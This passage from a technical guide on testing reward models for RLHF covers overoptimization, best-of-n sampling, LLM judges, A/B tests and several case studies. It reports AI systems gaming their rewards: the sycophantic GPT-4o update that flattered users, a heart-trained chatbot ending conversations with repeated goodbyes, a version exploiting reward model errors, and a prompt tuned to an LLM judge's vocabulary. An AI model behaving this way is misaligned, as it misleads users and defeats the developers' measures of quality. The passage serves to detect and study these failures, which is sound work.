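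The method can also edit the reward model so that it relies less on the top-ranked features. Liu and colleagues tried this on votes from a public chatbot-comparison site, selecting votes where style conflicted with the voter's choice. Five reward models had accuracies between 20% and 51% before the edits, which raised accuracy by 18 percentage points on average.

Selecting test pairs by individual votes can push a reward model's accuracy below 50% even when the model is unbiased. Suppose 70% of people prefer the longer of two answers. If the test set contains only votes for the shorter one, a reward model that correctly predicts the majority gets every pair wrong. The edited model may score better by moving away from what most people want. To rule this out, the tester can collect ten or more new votes on each pair in a sample of the selected pairs.

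### Confidence of tone

Tone is harder to test than length because its value depends on whether the answer is right. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a related feature, positive tone, in a reward model trained on Anthropic's public preference data. The model ranked 26% of the pairs against the annotators' choices, and rewriting the responses to sound more positive increased the disagreement. But the annotators had judged only the original responses, and might have chosen differently between the rewritten ones.

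A better test of confidence starts with questions that have known answers. The tester writes a correct and a wrong answer to each, and gives each one a confident and a cautious version with the same content. Some people choose between the two versions without help, and others see the correct answer first. The results might look like this invented example:

| Answer | Reward model's prediction for the confident version | Readers without help | Readers who know the correct answer |
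|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 74% | 71% | 78% |
| Wrong | 72% | 69% | 20% |

This reward model predicts ordinary readers' choices within three points, so by that standard it has no bias. But it rewards confidence in wrong answers almost as much as in correct ones, and readers who know the correct answers strongly disagree with that scoring. Whether it passes depends on whether the developer claims only to predict choices or also to measure what serves people well.

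People's reactions to style also vary with the kind of prompt. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested lists on single-sentence questions from a public chatbot site, and numbered answers often suit such questions. Someone who has just lost a parent may find a bulleted reply less welcome. If most of the unexplained loss in deployment comes from emotional support, the tester should repeat the edits on those prompts and collect new human judgments before assuming that a preference for lists is harmless there.

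## Testing on the responses that optimization produces

Even if users send the same kinds of prompt that annotators saw, optimization changes the responses. With best-of-64 sampling, a developer shows users the highest-scoring of 64 responses, which is text that is rare in ordinary test data. Whether this sampling helps depends on responses in the top 64th of the policy's output. Only about 3% of randomly drawn pairs contain such a response, so a test on 1,000 pairs includes about 30 that do.

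### Why optimization finds the errors

Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of five answers to a question about removing red wine from a carpet. The answers' true scores are those that would reproduce the rates at which people choose among them.

| Answer | True score | Reward model's score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and complete | 2.0 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| B: correct, but omits a step | 1.5 | 1.3 | −0.2 |
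| C: polished and confident, but partly wrong | 1.2 | 2.2 | +1.0 |
| D: vague | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| E: off topic | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The errors average zero, and the reward model ranks eight of the ten possible pairs correctly. Now suppose the developer draws several different answers at random and keeps the one with the highest score. The average results are:

| Answers drawn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
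|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score for the answer kept | 1.10 | 1.70 | 1.96 | 2.10 | 2.20 |
| True score of the answer kept | 1.10 | 1.46 | 1.47 | 1.36 | 1.20 |

The more answers the developer draws, the more likely C is to be among them, and C is always selected when it is. The reward model's score keeps rising while the true score rises and then falls, a pattern called overoptimization.

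Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an imperfect score doesn't have to cause a decline. Suppose, for example, that the errors are unrelated to the true scores, both follow bell curves, and the errors have a quarter of the true scores' variance. Each extra point of reward then brings 0.8 points of true score on average, however hard the developer optimizes. This is less than the reward model predicts, but more optimization still helps. A decline requires errors that are especially large among the highest-scoring responses, like the error on C.

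The same thing can happen when developers optimize only a prompt and not the model. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that passed an LLM judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had the system use the judge's favored vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not improve.

### How far best-of-n sampling moves the responses

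Researchers usually measure the strength of optimization by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one:

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{new}}\left[\log \frac{P_{\text{new}}(y)}{P_{\text{start}}(y)}\right]$$

The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is the average, over responses from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old probability. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed.

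For best-of-n sampling, no training is needed to calculate it. If a response scores higher than a share u of the starting policy's responses, selection multiplies its probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected responses gives

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

| n | KL divergence | Average percentile of the response kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80th |
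| 16 | 1.84 | 94th |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98th |

The formula assumes that no two responses have the same score. Wahi presents it as an upper bound, because ties make the divergence smaller. If a policy always writes the same response, the divergence is zero, even with n = 64.

The divergence doesn't measure how much damage the errors will do. Wahi points out that a small change can make an already common flaw much more common, while a large change can produce responses that the reward model scores accurately. Two policies with the same divergence may also have changed in different ways, so a limit that is safe for best-of-n sampling may not be safe for reinforcement learning.

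### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

The best-known measurements of overoptimization come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), then at OpenAI. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized policies against each of the smaller models and recorded how the gold model's score changed. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the change in gold score:

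$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the optimization method. Roughly, α describes the early gains and β how quickly errors reduce them. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would peak at a KL divergence of 4, or an n of about 150, and all the gains would be lost at an n of about 24 million. Larger reward models and more training data generally allowed higher gold scores before the decline.

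Because the gold reward model judged the results, not people, the curves can't tell a developer when users would start to dislike the responses.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with LLM judges. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on medical questions, using GPT-4o mini to score its answers against written criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o mini rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

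A constant bias in either judge would not make one score fall while the other rises. But the stronger judge's errors could also change as the responses change, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so people still need to check some of the later responses.

### Does accuracy predict the results of training?

Training a policy costs far more than scoring a benchmark, so developers would like a reward model's accuracy on existing response pairs to predict how good the trained policy will be. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes to test whether it does. They used nine reward models to score 16 responses that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had written to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired the top-scoring response to each prompt with one of the others and trained a copy of Llama on these pairs with DPO. They then put the nine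 policies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes.

The best policy scored 1216 and the original model 1178, which implies that users would prefer the trained policy about 55% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original, but within the margin of error. The reward models' accuracy on earlier human votes from the same site had a correlation of 0.77 with the policies' scores.

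With only nine policies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures and highlighted the one that correlated best, which tends to exaggerate its correlation. A reward model's success at ranking 20 existing language models had almost no correlation with the results. That makes sense, because recognizing the better of two companies' models is a different task from picking the best of 16 responses by one model.

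Malik and colleagues found a higher correlation for best-of-n sampling. They had 113 reward models select from 16 responses by Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, on seven benchmarks. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results across the benchmarks.

The researchers then trained the same policy with 17 of the reward models, using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Benchmark accuracy helped identify poor reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. This held only for reward models that came from the same line of models as the policy and had been trained on similar prompts. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often gave much worse results despite high benchmark scores, even though that model and Tulu share a base model. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying a successful reward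 model's recipe to one's own model instead of using the top-scoring reward model directly.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3-8B policy with each of two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. Both policies earned steadily higher rewards. However, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction-following, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

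Lai and colleagues attribute this to "spurious correctness", meaning that the judge reaches correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. A judge might correctly choose the kinder reply to someone upset about a failed presentation, but explain that it has better bullet points. A policy trained with that judge could learn to write more bullet points instead of kinder replies. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

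The explanation is plausible, but two judges are too few to establish it. Qwen3-14B also belongs to the same family as the policy, which could have helped, given what Malik and colleagues found. The measure of reasoning is partly circular too. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them, and it was also the judge with the fewest unsound reasons on all three benchmarks.

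### Some errors do more harm than others

Ordinary accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally, even though some errors barely affect training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* derives which ones matter for policy gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes PPO. In the simplest case, where learning one response doesn't affect similar ones, training changes a response's log-probability, up to a constant shared by all responses, at the rate

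$$P(y)\,\big[r(y) - \bar r\,\big]$$

where P(y) is its current probability, r(y) its reward and r̄ the policy's average reward. A wrong reward has little effect if the policy almost never writes the response. It is usually harmless too if the reward is below average, because training then makes the response rarer anyway.

Some reward model errors even help training. Suppose a policy writes a mediocre response 30% of the time, an excellent one 1% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 0.8, 1 and −1 respectively. The average reward is −0.44. The formula gives 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.372 for the mediocre response and 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.0144 for the excellent one. Training therefore promotes the mediocre response about 26 times as fast, and the policy can get stuck on it for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response a reward of −1 would steer the policy towards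 the excellent one sooner.

The researchers turned this into harm-aware accuracy, which ignores a wrongly ranked pair if the reward model scores the rejected response below the policy's average for that prompt. For example, if the average is 0 and the reward model gives the chosen response −2 and the rejected one −1, the error doesn't count because training will discourage both. This is sensible when the chosen response is mediocre, but it can hide a serious error if the chosen response is the best one the policy can write.

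One study trained four policies with each of 13 reward models and scored the policies with another reward model. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted these scores better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations were all below 0.4 and some were negative.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) found stronger correlations in a simpler simulation. The researchers trained ten reward models on the same data after flipping different shares of the labels, then treated each in turn as the true standard for the other nine. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy optimized against it was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for PPO. The reward models differed mainly in random label noise, so this experiment probably understates the problems systematic biases cause.

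Their results do help with choosing test pairs. Accuracy was most informative for best-of-n sampling when the better response ranked in the middle and the worse one near the bottom, and for PPO when the better response ranked near the top and the worse one in the middle. With the same labeling budget, comparing more responses to each prompt also made the test more predictive.

### More accurate judges can train worse policies

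In creative-writing experiments, Raychev and colleagues compared judges that write out their reasoning with judges that give only a verdict. A larger model supplied the judges' training labels and also served as the gold judge. At every size tested, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, training with the verdict-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating from the gold judge. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which usually means winning about 67% of comparisons.

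More training could also make a judge more accurate but less useful for training policies. One reasoning judge trained a better policy when its accuracy was 79.2% than it did after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%. But larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

We can't yet conclude that reasoning makes judges worse for training, because the two kinds of judge also learned through different algorithms, and the gold judge, which gave only verdicts, may have shared preferences with the verdict-only judges. When the researchers had another LLM compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the verdict-only judge's policy 42 times, which is consistent with no difference. In one setting, 94% of the stories from that policy's highest-rated version had the same opening line. Someone comparing two stories at a time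 would not notice this, so a tester should also read many responses from the same policy together.

### Why the answers differ

These experiments measured different things:

| Experiment | Use of the reward model | Judge of the result | Did accuracy predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | DPO on the original model's responses | Chatbot Arena users | Correlation of 0.77 across nine policies |
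| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16 sampling | Benchmarks, mostly with checkable answers | Correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models |
| Malik and colleagues | PPO | Benchmarks, mostly with checkable answers | Only for weak reward models, and only with matching lineage |
| Lai and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Benchmarks | No, for one pair of judges |
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-n sampling and PPO | Another reward model | Correlations of 0.75 and 0.64 |
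| *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* | Policy gradient | Another reward model | Correlations below 0.4 |
| Raychev and colleagues | DPO on fresh responses | A larger LLM judge | Often the reverse, when comparing kinds of judge |

The method of optimization explains part of the difference. Best-of-n sampling can only choose among responses the starting policy writes. Frick and colleagues' version of DPO also learned only from the original model's responses, so the reward models never scored the new responses training produced. In PPO and in Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the policy kept writing new responses and earning rewards for them, which gave it more opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors.

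The correlation also depends on the range of reward models tested. It is higher when the test includes some very bad models, because those are easy to identify. If accuracy and results correlate at 0.87 across a wide range of models, the correlation falls to 0.40 among models with a quarter of that spread in accuracy, assuming the scatter in results stays the same. A benchmark that helps a developer reject bad reward models may therefore be little help in choosing among good ones.

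The responses in benchmark pairs can differ from those a policy produces in training, so some of a reward model's errors show up only in tests on the policy's own responses.

### Predicting failures before training

A tester can sometimes predict which behaviors optimization will make more common by looking only at the starting policy's responses. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive such a prediction for agreement with a user's false belief. Suppose the starting policy agrees with a share p of false beliefs and corrects the user otherwise. In the standard formulation of reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, the ideal policy for a given prompt agrees at the rate

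$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{agree}) = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over agreeing responses, m₀ is the same average over correcting ones, r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. If p is 50% and m₁ is twice m₀, agreement rises to 67%. If the starting policy never agrees, there is nothing to amplify.

Weak optimization increases sycophancy if responses that agree with the user score higher on average than those that don't. Under strong optimization, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose half of a policy's responses correct the user and score 1. The other half agree with the user, and 90% of these score 0 while 10% score 4. Agreeing responses average only 0.4, so weak optimization reduces sycophancy. With best-of-4 sampling, the share of responses that agree falls from 50% to 23%, so a test at n = 4 alone would wrongly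 suggest that optimization reduces sycophancy in general. But the share rises to 56% with best-of-16 and 96% with best-of-64, because larger samples are more likely to include an agreeing response that scores 4.

Shapira and colleagues also show that, if the Bradley-Terry model holds, the average reward gap has the same sign as the average log-odds with which people choose an agreeing response over a correcting one. Correction can therefore score higher on average even when a majority prefers agreement on most pairs. For example, if 55% of people choose agreement on nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% do on the tenth, the average log-odds are −0.11.

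To test the prediction, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers applied best-of-n sampling to ordinary responses, sycophancy rose with n on those questions and fell on the others, as predicted. The same reward model measured the gap in average scores and selected the responses, so the result mainly shows that a gap measured on deliberately written responses carries over to ordinary ones. The researchers didn't check whether human preferences had caused the gap.

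*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule with full training runs on robots. Its reward models score images of a robot carrying out an instruction, such as opening the middle drawer. Training with one of these models raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer 10.9 points more often. Training with a reward based on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete raised success by 13.9 points, with little change in how often the robot opened the wrong drawer.

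The usual checks would have missed the problem, because the reward model scored successes above failures 85% of the time and the success rate rose. But in most failures the robot achieved very little. When successes were compared only with wrong-drawer failures, the reward model scored the success higher just 54% of the time. Before training, wrong-drawer failures scored 0.61 on average, successes 0.64, and all attempts 0.32. Since successes and wrong-drawer failures both scored well above average, training made both more common.

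Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that requires one batch of attempts by the starting policy. The tester labels each attempt's outcome, scores all the attempts, and predicts that a failure will become more common if its average score is higher than that of competing outcomes. The predictions held in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of them before training. In one block-stacking task, they correctly predicted in which of three arrangements the policy would stack the wrong block more often. The rate rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

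The same check could work for a chatbot. A tester might label which responses state an error confidently and compare their average score with the average for all responses to the same prompts. This requires labels for the behavior but no preference judgments. However, it can't predict behaviors that the starting policy never shows, and long training can create new ones, so the tester still needs to examine the responses that optimization produces.

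### A test at several strengths of optimization

To test best-of-n sampling, the tester can draw 64 responses to each prompt, then select the first response, the best of the first 4, the best of the first 16 and the best of all 64. The prompts should be new to both the reward model and the policy. For each selected response, the tester records the reward model's predicted chance that people prefer it to a separate random response from the starting policy. People who didn't label the training data then compare the two responses without knowing which is which.

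The tester should also have people compare each setting directly with the one before. The results might look like this invented example, with about 780 judgments for each observed rate:

| Setting | Predicted win rate against the starting policy | Observed | Observed win rate against the previous setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 72% | 68% | 68% |
| Best of 16 | 84% | 71% | 54% |
| Best of 64 | 90% | 65% | 43% |

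Plotting the predicted and observed rates against the KL divergence shows where they separate. Here the reward model is nearly calibrated at n = 4 but overestimates the win rate by 13 points at n = 16. People still prefer best-of-16 to best-of-4, so the extra optimization helps at n = 16, though less than predicted, but it does harm at n = 64.

Testers need fewer judgments to find the turning point if they compare settings directly with each other. Distinguishing win rates of 70% and 65% against the starting policy takes about 1,400 judgments per setting. The same difference implies that the weaker setting would win about 44% of direct comparisons, and 780 judgments are more than enough to distinguish that from 50%. If the 64 draws include the 16 used for the smaller setting, the best of 64 will be the same response as the best of 16 on about a quarter of prompts. The tester can count these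 as ties, half a win for each setting, without collecting a label.

The tester should set the stopping rule before seeing any labels. One reasonable rule is to move to a stronger setting only if the 95% confidence interval for its win rate against the current setting is entirely above 50%. In the example, the interval for best-of-16 is about 50.5% to 57.5%, so it passes, and best-of-64 fails. If the developer plans to use the margins as well as the ranking, the tester should also set a limit on the gap between predicted and observed rates. With a limit of ten percentage points, best-of-16 would fail too.

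The rule should also cover serious failures, because a harmful behavior can become more common while the average preference improves, as happened with the wrong drawers. Experts may need to label these failures if ordinary annotators can't recognize them. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 responses at each setting, so the tester should choose the few most important failures in advance.

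Reinforcement learning requires the same test on saved versions of the policy, for example at KL divergences of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Human labels at every step would cost too much, so a practical compromise is to have an independent LLM judge grade responses every 20 steps, as Yang and colleagues did, and to have people compare a few versions on either side of any apparent peak in its grades. If people disagree with the judge more often on later versions, its errors are changing with the policy and its grades can no longer be used to locate the peak.

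Choosing the best version is also a form of optimization, and it can favor a version that scored well because of errors in the test. If ten versions are equally good and each measured win rate has a standard error of 2 points, the highest will look about 3 points better than it is, on average. The tester should therefore measure the chosen version again with new prompts and new labels before reporting how much people prefer it.

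## Comparing predictions with what live users do

Annotators do assigned tasks, usually on prompts they didn't write, while live users have their own reasons for asking and can ignore a response, react to it or leave. A developer can check whether a reward model predicts what live users do by running an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different policies and compares their behavior.

### Recording the prediction first

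Before the test, the developer has each candidate policy answer the same recent user prompts and records the reward model's average score for its answers. Scores have no natural unit, so the developer must convert them into a prediction about behavior, which can be done using past A/B tests. If each rise of 0.1 in the average score came with 2% more return visits, a candidate that scores 0.15 higher than the current policy should bring 3% more.

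The developer then assigns users to policies at random. Assigning whole users is better than assigning single messages, because one reply can affect how someone reacts to the next. For the same reason, the developer should calculate the uncertainty by resampling users. The comparison should include everyone assigned to a policy, even people who stop using the product, because leaving them out would make a policy that drives away dissatisfied users look more popular than it is.

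Suppose return visits rise by 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 1.5%. Then the reward model predicted the right direction but overestimated the increase. It may still help the developer choose which candidates to test, since every A/B test uses traffic and takes days.

Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, tested predictions of this kind at Meta. Their scorer was trained on user behavior instead of choices between responses, and it predicts whether a user will return within six hours. They used earlier A/B tests to convert its scores into predicted changes in engagement over seven days, then fixed the conversion before testing it on 113 later comparisons between a candidate and its control. They counted the system as predicting a change if the predicted interval excluded zero, and as correct if the observed interval excluded zero on the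 same side. The system's F1 score, which combines the share of predicted changes that were correct with the share of real changes it detected, was 81.1%. It never predicted a change in the wrong direction. The raw scores had an F1 of 34.3% and predicted the wrong direction 31 times, so a score can mislead even when a calibrated system built on it works well.

The researchers made the predictions before the A/B tests but did not fix the analysis in advance. The 113 comparisons came from only eight experiments, and some shared a policy, so they were not independent. Predictions matched the test results best when the two policies differed in general capability, and were less reliable when the policies were similarly capable, though developers often have to choose between similar policies.

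### What each signal measures

Each kind of user behavior supports a different claim:

| Signal | What it records | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Click | Something on the screen attracted the user | Wording, position, curiosity |
| Heart or thumbs-up | A user felt like reacting | Flattery, sign-offs, who tends to react |
| Vote between two responses | Which one the user preferred when seeing both | Length, style, errors the user can't see |
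| Continued use | The user sent another message or came back | Habit, dependence, a question still unanswered |
| Later outcome | What happened after the user acted on the response | Everything else in the user's life |

A model can learn to predict a signal such as a thumbs-up without learning to judge responses. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's social chatbots, describes how users often skipped the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer. Models trained to predict the thumbs-up therefore favored long answers over clarifying questions. Some kinds of conversation also attracted far more reactions than others, so a model could predict reactions well by recognizing the kind of conversation.

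*Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) ranks 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit only against other answers to the same question, because votes depend partly on how many people see a post. Answers with more votes tended to have more emotional appeal and more memorable phrasing. Language models asked to write more engaging answers mainly added explicit reasoning. An LLM judge that favored explicit reasoning in the same way would predict these votes poorly, although the votes don't measure correctness.

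### A model of heart reactions

Users of the chatbot Meta AI can press and hold a response to add a heart, which they do for about one response in 1,000. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts from a million conversations, a tenth of which included a heart. On 5,000 later conversations, the model scored a response with a heart above one without 85% of the time.

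The researchers then had the reward model score ten past policies' responses to the same 10,000 prompts. None of these policies had been trained directly to get heart reactions from users. The policies' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions recorded in A/B tests. With only ten policies, the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.80 to 0.99. The correlation also doesn't show whether the predicted changes were the right size, since it would still be 0.95 if every prediction were doubled.

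Next, the researchers trained three versions of a Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. They randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. Dividing each version's average score by the baseline's gives an implied change to compare with the observed one:

| Version | Weight on hearts | Average heart score | Implied change | Observed change (95% interval) | Responses with "bye" |
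|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0.0221 | | | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 0.0260 | +18% | +9.7% (0.7% to 18.7%) | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 0.0293 | +33% | +28% (18.7% to 37.4%) | 2.8% |

The scores are about 20 times the real heart rate, at least partly because hearts were so common in the training data. Only the relative changes are therefore comparable. Han and colleagues treated every message as independent, so the intervals are too narrow if some users give hearts much more often than others. Doubling the variance would make the 9.7% rise indistinguishable from zero, but not the 28% rise.

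Both implied changes fall within the intervals, so the reward model still predicted hearts fairly well after the policy had trained on it. But the policy had also developed unwanted behaviors. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the aggressive version ended conversations unnecessarily with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!". When users typed gibberish, it sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply.

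The goodbyes probably caused little of the 28% rise. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. If that also held in the A/B test, increasing the share of these messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would raise the overall heart rate by only about 2%. The more cheerful tone may explain more of the rise, which was largest in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

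The aggressive version's average helpfulness score fell from 1.53 to 1.28. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this 0.25 difference means about 56% of annotators would prefer the baseline's response. Han and colleagues describe it as a 16% drop, but percentages mean little for a score with no natural zero.

### Do hearts show satisfaction?

The A/B tests checked whether the reward model could predict hearts, but not whether hearts show satisfaction. As evidence that they do, Han and colleagues compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of responses that received a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for a thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for a thumbs-down. The analysis adjusted for first-day usage and other factors.

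This is weak evidence that getting more hearts makes users more satisfied. Someone who already likes chatbots may give more hearts and keep coming back, whatever the responses are like. Even if hearts did cause people to stay, the effect would be tiny. The aggressive version raised the heart rate from 0.1% to 0.128%, or 0.028 percentage points. If ten points raise the odds of staying by 8%, 0.028 points raise them by about 0.02%.

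A direct test would compare retention among the users randomly assigned to each version, but Han and colleagues report only hearts for that experiment. They also warn that retention is harder to predict than hearts. Even higher retention would not show that the responses were good, since people can return to a chatbot out of habit. The heart model was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones.

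### Fifteen generations of social chatbots

*CharacterFlywheel* covers 15 generations of the model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from models that predicted trained annotators' preferences. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested eight new versions in seven-day A/B tests, and seven increased engagement over the baseline.

Nie and colleagues measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of test periods, such as days, in which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of use among people who used the chatbot at all. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

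The average number of messages per active user can fall even if nobody uses the product less. If 100 users send ten messages each and a new policy attracts 20 more who send two each, the average drops from 10 to 8.7. Testers should therefore also report total use per person assigned to each policy, counting people who never return as zero.

The version that failed, V12, raised breadth by only 0.05% and lowered depth by 2.9%. Yet on conversations from public users, the reward models had rated its responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for most successful versions. On conversations from internal testing, the figure was only 43.7%.

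Nie and colleagues conclude that V12 had exploited errors in the reward model. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. The next three versions stayed below 65% and engagement rose again, but one failure isn't enough to determine where the limit should be. The disagreement between public and internal conversations is a more useful warning, because it was visible before launch and meant that the predicted gain depended on the prompts. Emoji use had also jumped around V11 and V12, but V11 raised depth by 18.2%, so emojis alone don't explain V12's failure.

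The 70.7% win rate is a prediction about preferences, so another possible explanation is that people preferred V12's responses but still talked to it less. Asking users to compare responses from V12 and the previous version in a blind test would help distinguish this from an error in the reward model.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

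Before launch, the model's scores on OpenAI's test sets were generally favorable, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user signals and later called this the wrong decision.

ChatGPT's A/B tests look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Thumbs ratings were also part of the training reward, so the validation was partly circular. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blames too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

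This case shows that users can react favorably to a model with a serious fault. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behavioral problems even when A/B tests look good, and to testing for sycophancy. One such test could measure how often each candidate model agrees with a user's false belief. The case doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings, since OpenAI published no figures from the A/B test and describes its account of the causes as an early assessment.

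### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Votes on Chatbot Arena are closer to the choices that reward models learn from, because users see two responses to their own prompt and pick one. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checked two reward models against such votes, excluding ties. The company that runs the site built one of the models from more than five million human comparisons. The other is a publicly available version of Skywork-Reward-V2.

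| Kind of prompt | Votes | Accuracy of the site's model | Accuracy of the public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Math | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Specialist knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

The samples are small, so the margins of error are about four to nine points. The site's model may also have an advantage if its training data came from the same users, and leaving out ties probably raises accuracy. Because each comparison has only one vote, neither set of figures shows how close the models are to the label ceiling.

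The researchers also used each reward model to rank 18 language models and compared the rankings with the site's public leaderboards. The rankings from the site's model had correlations of 0.85 to 0.87 with the leaderboards for coding, math and specialist knowledge. The public model's correlations were 0.51, 0.54 and 0.25, respectively. Its ranking was worst for specialist knowledge, although it predicted individual votes better there than for coding.

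Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, looked for the policies that reward models misjudge. They had five reward models score policies' answers to 805 questions and compared the averages with the policies' ratings on Chatbot Arena. Higher-rated policies generally scored higher, but some scored far higher than users' votes justified, especially those trained on preference data. The size of the error for a pair of policies is the mismatch degree:

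$$\text{MD} = \frac{|\hat P - P|}{\max(P,\,1-P)}$$

Here P is the win rate that users' votes imply and P̂ is the reward model's average prediction. If votes imply that a policy wins 40% of comparisons and the reward model predicts 78%, the mismatch is 0.38/0.6, or 0.63. The mismatch for Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small preference-trained model, against GPT-4o mini was between 0.51 and 0.64 for four of the reward models and 0.16 for the fifth. Some of this mismatch may arise because the questions were not the ones Arena users had voted on.

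To correct the error, Zhu and colleagues lowered all the overrated policy's scores by the same amount, chosen so that the predicted win rate matched the votes. They then used the adjusted scores to relabel pairs and retrain the reward model. One model's accuracy on a benchmark's chat pairs rose from 68.7% to 73.9%. But the correction lowers the scores of the policy's good answers as much as those of its bad ones. Emojis had been 2.4 times as common in winning responses as in losing ones, and after the correction they were 0.6 times as common. The method may therefore have replaced a bias towards emojis with a bias against them. Testing the effect of emojis separately, with human judgments, would show whether it did.

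### Harm that appears later

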